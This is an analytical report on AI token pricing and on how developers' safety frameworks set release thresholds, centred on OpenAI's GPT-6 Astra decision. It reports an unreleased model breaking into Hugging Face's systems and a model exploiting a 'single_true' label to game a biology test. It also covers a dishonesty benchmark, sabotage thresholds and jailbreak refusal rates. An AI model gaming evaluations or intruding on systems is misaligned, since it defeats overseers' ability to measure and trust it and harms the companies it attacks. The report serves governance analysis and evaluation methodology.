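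Customers can change the cost of a task by choosing how much effort a model puts into reasoning. Astra cost $0.82 per task at the lowest setting and $3.26 at the highest. Willison, a programmer who tests each new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, found a wider range with GPT-6.2 Astra. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at maximum effort, compared with 18.37 and 63.21 cents on the older GPT-6 Astra. After a 20% price cut, the same request was therefore 37% cheaper at high effort but 40% more expensive at maximum. A customer who left the setting at maximum could easily have saved nothing, though Willison ran a single prompt once per setting and a repeat might give different numbers.

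Effort settings can also make part of a product line redundant. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, from Sol, the largest, to Terra and then Luna. In tests by Artificial Analysis, for every effort setting of Terra, either Sol or Luna did at least as well for the same cost or less (*How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost*, 2026).

Cost per task has its own weaknesses. It depends on the tasks, so a company that asks only short questions won't see the savings that Astra shows on long tasks. Figures from different months also aren't safely comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July at $1.04 per task, but the September results imply a score of 47 and a cost of about $2.04, evidently because the firm had made its tests harder.

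### Rationing when capacity is short

When demand exceeds a developer's computing capacity, the developer can raise the price until demand falls enough, or keep the price and limit how much each customer can use. Developers often prefer limits because a price rise would affect every customer, including those who have already built software around the model, and the developer might have to reverse it as soon as new machines arrived.

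OpenAI permanently limits how many tokens a customer can process each minute, but raises the limit automatically as the customer spends more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists limits of 1 million tokens a minute on the "Build" tier and 40 million on the "Grow" tier. Customers on both tiers pay the same price per token, but the bigger spenders can use much more computing capacity.

Under Anthropic's staged plan for rationing Fable 5, API customers were to keep full access throughout, while subscribers were to have free access until 22 June and then need usage credits, Cabili reported. Putting API customers first makes financial sense for Anthropic. The agent task described above would have brought in $90 through the API. A subscriber who ran the same task within the plan's limits would have used the same computing but paid nothing beyond the monthly fee. Credits let Anthropic charge for that use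 without changing the subscription price. The two free weeks also let subscribers try the model before deciding whether to pay extra for it.

Anthropic interrupted this plan when it suspended access to Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to capacity, so it is hard to know how well the staged approach would have worked. By 16 June, Artificial Analysis was describing the model as unavailable. By the time of Fable 5.2, Anthropic was offering its top model on all its main paid plans.

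OpenAI limits subscribers' use by counting some kinds of use more heavily against their allowance. Under its rate card for large businesses, fast mode costs twice the standard rate for customers who pay in dollars, but uses up a subscriber's allowance 2.5 times as quickly. Ultrafast costs six times the standard rate in dollars and uses up the allowance eight times as quickly. The multipliers are higher for subscribers, perhaps because they would otherwise have little reason not to turn on the faster modes.

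### How fast prices are falling

The best-known recent estimate comes from Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. Across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, he found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or roughly 13-fold per year.

He fixes a score, finds the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, and tracks how that minimum cost changes. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. This 750-fold fall is far from typical. A rate of 13-fold per year would give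 a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

Other researchers have reached very different figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study of prices at a fixed level of performance, reviews two of them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the level of performance. Erol and colleagues measured the "cost of pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer. (If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, the cost of pass is 20 cents.) They found that it fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. Because the results depend so much on the test, Roodman's 13-fold figure is best read as an average over the five benchmarks he chose, and it is a poor forecast for any particular kind of work.

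The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall faster than the prices customers pay. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) pointed out that Epoch AI did not measure average prices. Customers who always want the best model have seen a much smaller decline. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025, costs $75 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2, a far better model, costs $40. If the price of Anthropic's best model had fallen 13-fold in a year, it would now be about $6.

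A benchmark can exaggerate the decline too. Developers know which tests people watch, and a small model trained with those tests in mind may match an older, larger model on them but fall short of it on unfamiliar work. On the other hand, tracking the price of a fixed score leaves out the value of tasks that older models couldn't do at any price.

Competition has sometimes cut the cost of using models quickly. In July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, models close to the best became two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Fable 5 at $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75. Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, nearly matched GPT-5.5 at less than a third of the cost. Kimi K3 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.80. Among lower-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 for $0.21 per task. A version of V4 Flash, from the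 Chinese developer DeepSeek, then scored 50 for about $0.028, almost seven-eighths less, on a chart that Willison described.

Price drops like these are too fast for cheaper chips to explain. New models may need less computing for the same result, or sellers may be accepting smaller margins, but these explanations can't be distinguished using list prices alone. A company that charges several times its serving costs can cut prices substantially if it has to.

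Some customers are pushing for such cuts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". This evidence is only one survey and some anecdotes, and Anthropic's revenue was growing fast at the time, but it suggests that buyers now watch their total bill, which falling token prices have not kept down.

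### What token billing rewards

A developer that charges by the token earns more when the same work takes more tokens. The developer also decides how to split text into tokens, counts them, and trains the model that generates them.

A developer can change a customer's bill without changing the price per token by changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses a tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7, which produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than its earlier ones. A document that used to count as 1 million tokens now counts as about 1.3 million, so at $5 per million tokens, the charge for reading it rises from $5 to about $6.50. There may be good technical reasons for splitting text more finely. Customers won't see the increase if they only compare the list prices of an old model and a new one, but they can measure it by running the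 same document through both.

A single tokenizer can usually represent the same text in several ways. If its vocabulary contains "token", "tok" and "en", the word "token" could be one token or two. The model produces one of these sequences, but the customer normally sees only the finished text, so a dishonest seller could overcharge by reporting a longer sequence than the model produced. Charging by the character would remove this incentive, because the customer can count the characters.

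Customers can't count hidden reasoning tokens because the text never appears in the reply. Google Cloud reports how many reasoning tokens each request used, but this is still the seller's own count. A customer can make a rough check by timing the response. If a model usually writes 100 tokens a second and answers after 10 seconds, a charge for 5,000 tokens should raise suspicion. But speed varies with server load, so this would catch only gross overcounting. A proper audit would need somebody independent to see the reasoning, or at least the seller's records of it, and developers have commercial reasons to keep both private.

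A seller can benefit from longer reasoning by setting a higher default, without misreporting anything. Take the request from the first section, with 2 cents of input, 5 cents of visible output and 15 cents of hidden reasoning. Suppose the model would answer just as well with no reasoning, so that the customer could pay 7 cents instead of 22. If the seller makes the same percentage margin on every token, reasoning by default more than triples its profit per request. It would make more profit overall even if it lost two-thirds of the requests to a competitor as a result.

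That calculation assumes that the seller has idle machines and that customers are slow to notice the unnecessary tokens. If the seller is already short of capacity, those tokens replace ones that other customers would have paid for, and the seller gains nothing. Published figures for cost per task help customers notice sooner, and OpenAI evidently believes it can win business by advertising fewer tokens. OpenAI again promised better results from fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

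Subscriptions create the opposite incentive. The monthly fee is fixed, so each extra reasoning token adds to the seller's costs, and the seller does best if the model stops generating them as soon as the subscriber is satisfied. OpenAI has been moving some business customers away from this arrangement by charging large companies on its newer contracts per token instead of per message, according to OpenAI. Those customers now pay for the extra length of long answers, on which OpenAI used to lose money.

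## How safety frameworks set conditions for release

Developers' safety frameworks set out how they decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers three companies whose policies followed roughly the same outline. Under these policies, each company tests for dangerous abilities, usually before deployment, during training and after deployment, and halts development or deployment if its safeguards can't manage the risk.

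Companies' safety frameworks differ widely. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with certain abilities can't go on sale until the company's leadership judges its safeguards sufficient. Anthropic reports on all its models together every few months and assesses whether their benefits justify their risks. xAI, which developed the Grok models, has set maximum failure rates on particular tests.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

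In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the thresholds in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
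| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

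OpenAI requires a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry to have protection against theft, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and these must be in place before large-scale use inside the company. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines at the High level require only security controls. A model could therefore speed up OpenAI's research considerably without that ability triggering any specific safeguard on its sale.

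Before a release, staff run automated tests, each of which has a preset score suggesting that a model may have reached a threshold. They try to measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model by using its highest settings, giving it the best available tools and testing a version that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to use it.

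The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews releases. The group doesn't rely on a high score alone. It also considers other evidence, including how good the tests are, and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside experts. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It describes this cautious approach as an example of past practice and doesn't promise to follow it every time.

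If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, match each one to a safeguard, and estimate the risk that remains. To show that the safeguards work against malicious users, they can argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. OpenAI's suggested evidence includes how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) and how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

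OpenAI doesn't say how quick a fix has to be, or how many accounts would be too many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague, and objects that a model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. The second objection is weaker, because OpenAI gives automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and allows for others. The point about assurance is hard to answer, because OpenAI's condition for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and someone has to decide what is sufficient.

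At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. The safety advisory group can recommend the release, ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards, and OpenAI instructs it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The decision-maker appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can accept whatever risk remains, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. The board can reverse a decision. If OpenAI disclosed the two reports its framework requires, an outsider could check whether it produced them before a launch, but could only disagree with the conclusion.

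The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy new laws, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar for severe harm, starting at thousands of casualties. The newer framework sorts abilities into three tiers, and the upper two for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI seems to have kept its existing capability thresholds and paired them with a wider definition of harm.

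This second document also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI has no settled tiers for this risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A model's ability to manipulate people is therefore unlikely to stop its release.

### What happens at the Critical threshold

OpenAI's rule for models that reach Critical applies during development, whether or not the company plans to sell them. The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the time, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

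On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI was only then rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

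OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Whether this counts as halting further development depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. On a strict reading, OpenAI should also have stopped the smaller-scale work on Astra until it had a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, such as stronger isolation for software that the model writes. However, it specified them in announcements after it had built the model, not in the framework beforehand.

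A rule that a developer writes in advance is supposed to constrain it later, when delay has become expensive. OpenAI did accept costly delays, but the detailed conditions for releasing Astra came from people who already had it and wanted to release it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

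- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, as described earlier.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** With the model, a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, and it is capable enough of acting alone and deceiving them that serious sabotage is plausible.
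- **Automated research.** The model could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. For known weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it or steal it. Anthropic lists the protections it plans to have and expects to meet this standard, but says it can't guarantee that it will. It won't commit to following all the recommendations if its competitors do not.

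Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has on public sale on a chosen date. When it launches a model between reports, it has to publish a separate risk analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than all those it has already analysed. Anthropic can therefore release a slightly better model based on an earlier analysis. This saves work and makes sense if risk depends mainly on capability, but someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, usually under pressure to launch.

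In each report, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, states which thresholds it thinks it has crossed, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI asks whether it has sufficiently minimised the risk. The difference may be smaller in practice, since OpenAI's leadership can also accept residual risk. But Anthropic's test openly allows it to release a model it considers dangerous if it expects enough benefit. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

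The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on these reports. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions when the risk assessment is relevant to them. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. It must also get a review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

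An organisation can carry out such a review only if it has no financial interest in Anthropic and the trust approves it. The reviewers see nearly everything and publish their opinion unless the review is private. However, Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after it goes to the board, by which time the executives have normally approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Reviewers who disagree with a decision can therefore embarrass the company, but they can't prevent a release. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews earlier in future.

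### Measuring automated research

Anthropic has had more trouble defining the automated-research threshold than any other. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

Dramatic acceleration means doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which increases effective computing ninefold. Two years at that rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so dramatic acceleration would mean achieving that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because they also need computing power and time to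 run experiments.

The new rate also has to be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI is merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, suppose that progress would have dropped to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, but the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue and not accelerate. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it means a company could depend on AI for half of its progress and still be below the threshold.

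OpenAI set its equivalent threshold higher. One sign that a model has reached Critical is that, for several months, the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that pace, the jump from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. If automation tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have crossed this one. OpenAI would also count a model that was a better research scientist than any human, whatever the pace of progress. The two companies are trying to detect the same thing, so their different numbers suggest that neither has a firm basis for choosing one.

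### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and the possibility that a model will evade human control. The company also sets an alert threshold for its tests, intended to warn staff before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which one or more internal councils review and approve. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes the framework's examples of these councils: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

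For misuse, the 2025 version of the framework allows general release only after the responsible council finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This resembles OpenAI's procedure, except that a committee makes the decision instead of the chief executive. The alert threshold is a useful addition because safeguards take time to prepare. A company that starts only when a model has reached the capability level that requires them will have to delay the launch or hurry the work.

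xAI took a more numerical approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. To be fit for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that first finds out what a model answers to a neutral question, then checks whether it contradicts that answer when the prompt gives it a reason to lie.

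These criteria are clear enough that nobody needs to interpret the word "significantly". In a test with 200 restricted questions, for example, a model passes if it answers nine or fewer. But the limits can be lenient. A model could lie in 49% of the MASK scenarios and still pass. Chance also affects the results of small tests. A model that would answer 7% of all such questions in the long run has roughly a 10% chance of answering nine or fewer out of 200, and so of passing a test it should fail.

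The answer rate also depends heavily on who writes the questions. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If the model answered the rest, its answer rate was 8.5%, which would exceed a limit of 1 in 20. The same model might easily meet that limit on plainly worded questions. An answer rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also publishes how it chose the test and how hard the testers tried.

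An attacker can try repeatedly, so a 5% answer rate shouldn't be read as a 5% chance of harm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 14 attempts would give a better-than-even chance of at least one useful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, and a single answer is rarely enough to build a weapon.

### Numbers, descriptions and arguments

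One advantage of numerical rules is that a company can tell when it has broken them. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months, and the company's review a year later found that one set had finished three days late, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The review could not have established that delay if the policy had only required tests "regularly". It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and that one set had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required.

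The company then relaxed the rules. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing had made the tests worse, and replaced the specific safety margin with a general requirement because its methods couldn't support a precise figure. Both reasons are plausible, but they show the main weakness of numerical rules in this field. Developers often have to choose the numbers before anyone knows what they should be, which later gives them a respectable reason to change them.

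A condition that describes a capability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, is closer to what people fear and stays relevant when the tests change. But tests measure something narrower, such as whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and experts have to judge how much that would help a novice. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had started writing reports on sabotage risk for its most capable models, partly to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

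Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date lets developers measure the total gain since then. If they compared each model only with the one before, a long series of small gains could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release crossing the threshold. But the comparison gets harder every year, because fewer novices have worked without AI and testers have to reconstruct what people could do in 2021.

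The third approach is to require a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, have used safety cases for some time. The developer has to state its claim and the evidence for each part of it, so a critic can challenge a particular step. For example, if a developer argues that a model is safe because monitoring will catch misuse, a critic can ask how many attacks the monitoring missed in testing.

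Anthropic adopted this approach for future models after finding lists of required controls "overly rigid". Attackers and safeguards change quickly, so a developer could install every control on an old list and still be unsafe. But the approach depends on the judgment of the people who assess the argument, and Anthropic notes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good one. Under its current policy, its own executives decide whether an argument is adequate, though it thinks outside bodies should eventually do so.

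OpenAI has gone furthest in building disagreement into the process, though for training rather than release. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

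Under these guidelines, a colleague who did not write the safety case has to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The leader responsible for the run is also accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

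The head of safety, acting alone, could stop a training run, but under the *Preparedness Framework* even the entire advisory group can't stop a release if the chief executive wants to go ahead. OpenAI may have applied the veto to training first because the Hugging Face break-in happened inside the company, before the model involved had any customers. Stopping a training run also stops any products that would have come from it. But a veto over training offers no protection when a model trains safely and proves dangerous after its release to the public, which is the situation the release rules exist to handle.

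### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). Its researchers used 65 criteria, based on practice in other safety-critical industries, to assess how each company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

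The researchers found that companies generally did not state numerically how much risk they would accept, set capability thresholds for pausing development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had thought of yet. A numerical risk limit would be the highest probability of catastrophe a company is willing to tolerate, such as one in a million per year. xAI's pass marks, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 questions, only limit test results, and OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths defines the size of a disaster but not its acceptable probability.

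The scores are low partly because of the standard. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have decades of accident records, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes for estimating probabilities, and a number they invented might only look rigorous. The scores are also based on what companies wrote, and a company with a modest document could be careful in practice. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so its scores don't apply to the current documents. Still, the companies' best practices combined scored only 52%, so the low scores can't be explained just by companies being slow to copy each other.

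### Whether price or usage triggers a review

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a price cut as a reason to reassess a model. OpenAI's examples of changes that bring a release under its framework include a new leading model, an unexpectedly large gain in capability, publication of the weights, and significant new features, but not a change in price or in the number of users. The examples aren't exhaustive. When OpenAI changes how it offers an existing model, the general test is whether the earlier reports still reasonably apply. A large price cut could mean that a safeguards report no longer applies if the report relied on attackers being able to afford only a few attempts, but someone at OpenAI would have to notice the connection.

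OpenAI is least likely to re-evaluate a model after some of the changes that make it cheaper. If a model hasn't reached High, versions that OpenAI makes by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantisation normally need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This rule makes sense for capability, since these versions are usually no better than the original, but it doesn't account for how much cheaper they can be to use.

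OpenAI considers cost when it chooses which dangers to track. One of its criteria is that people couldn't already cause the harm with older tools at the same scale or "for that cost". Making an existing kind of attack much cheaper can therefore count as a new danger. But OpenAI applies this reasoning to whole categories of risk, and doesn't say that it reconsiders them when it changes a model's price. In its newer framework, it also commits to recording foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might no longer hold. A steep fall in price would be an obvious example, but OpenAI doesn't mention it.

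Anthropic's policy gives more weight to usage. Its threshold for misaligned AI depends on how heavily people rely on a model and what they let it access. A company could cross it by giving an existing model access to more of the company's systems, without making the model more capable. The threshold is based on the kind of use, however, and Anthropic sets no limit on the number of customers or tokens.

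Anthropic also makes cost part of its automated-research threshold. A model counts as able to replace the company's researchers only if it could do so at "competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If a researcher costs $1 million a year, a model that could do the same work for $8 million would be too expensive to count. If the model's cost fell to $4 million, it would meet the condition with no gain in ability. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year, so a model that is capable but too expensive might not stay below the threshold for long.

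The policy doesn't specify whether to use the price customers pay or Anthropic's cost of running the model, and the choice could decide the result. If the company's reported 85% margin compares revenue with serving costs, work that would cost $20 million at list prices costs Anthropic about $3 million. That work would be well within the factor of five at serving cost but far outside it at list prices. Serving cost seems the natural measure for a company using its own model, unless capacity is short. In that case, machines used for research can't serve paying customers, and the lost revenue is closer to the list price.

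## How test results are judged against a threshold

A safety framework describes a dangerous ability in words, so someone has to decide whether a model's numerical test score means it has that ability. OpenAI documented these decisions in unusual detail when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, publishing many of the scores alongside the values it compared them with.

### From a score to a ruling

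A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company can't safely test that directly, so it tests practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment has failed, because it thinks a lack of this skill is what holds novices back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four such tests. On three of them, the mark is roughly the 80th-percentile score among human experts. On the fourth, which tests hands-on knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

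| Test | Questions | Mark | Astra's raw score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's raw scores were above two of the four marks, but OpenAI counted three because it treats every refusal as a correct answer. It does this so that safety training can't hide an ability. On the test of hands-on knowledge, the percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the mark on this test, but they could easily give different results for a model that scored slightly lower.

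OpenAI has no formula for deciding whether a model that passes three of four tests meets the threshold. It suspects that two of the tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to be very informative. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, though it thinks laboratory studies with real novices might change that conclusion.

The marks for the Critical threshold in biology have a weaker basis. OpenAI introduced three new tests of biological design for Astra and chose their marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called setting each mark "difficult". Astra scored below the marks on all three tests and on an older one, where it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. A slightly more lenient panel could have set that mark low enough for Astra to reach.

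### Attempts, budgets and faulty tests

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on software, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each task and full credit if any attempt took control of the target. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 20% chance on each attempt would get full credit on about 67% of tasks. This scoring makes sense for software attacks because an attacker can run each attempt and see whether it works. It would make less sense for biology, where a novice with five different answers might not know which was right.

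Testers also have to decide how long a model can work and how many tokens it can use. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working together. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

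Most benchmarks allow far smaller budgets than this. If all 64 copies had written a hypothetical 100 tokens a second for the full 41 hours, they would have produced about 940 million tokens, costing about $47,000 at Astra's list price for output. That is a lot for a routine test, but a criminal group or a government could afford it. As token prices fall, attackers can afford more tokens, so testers have to raise their token budgets to keep up.

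A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some earlier versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". The score alone would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI found it by reading records of the model's work, and is retiring the test.

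### "Cannot rule out" and "has reached"

Evaluators can ask whether the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold, or whether it shows that the model hasn't. The choice matters most when the evidence is weak. Poor tests make release easier if a company adds safeguards only after it has shown that a model is dangerous, but harder if it adds them whenever it can't rule out danger. The second approach therefore gives the company a reason to improve its tests.

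Which standard makes sense depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose evaluators think there is a probability p that a model has reached a threshold. If they wrongly clear it, the expected damage is M. If they wrongly treat it as dangerous, the unnecessary delay and safeguards cost F. Treating it as dangerous is the better choice when:

**p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)**

In a made-up example, a false alarm costs $1 billion in delayed sales and blocked work, and wrongly clearing the model brings a one-in-ten chance of $200 billion in damage, so M is $20 billion. The company should then add safeguards if the probability that the model has reached the threshold is above about 5%. That standard is much closer to "cannot rule out" than to "has reached".

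The developer pays most of the cost of a false alarm, while most of the damage from a missed danger falls on other people. If the developer expected to bear only $1 billion of that damage, it would serve its own interests best by waiting to act until the probability of danger reached 50%.

Under the cautious standard, a company that relies on a saturated test will treat every new model as dangerous, because the test can no longer rule anything out. Customers and regulators then learn little from the label about how models differ, and the safeguards will block some work by security researchers trying to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

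### The Astra decision

On 7 August, OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule it out. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Still, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. The two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in was a separate measure.

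OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and judged its safeguards sufficient. The general release followed on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and approved defenders were to get access later.

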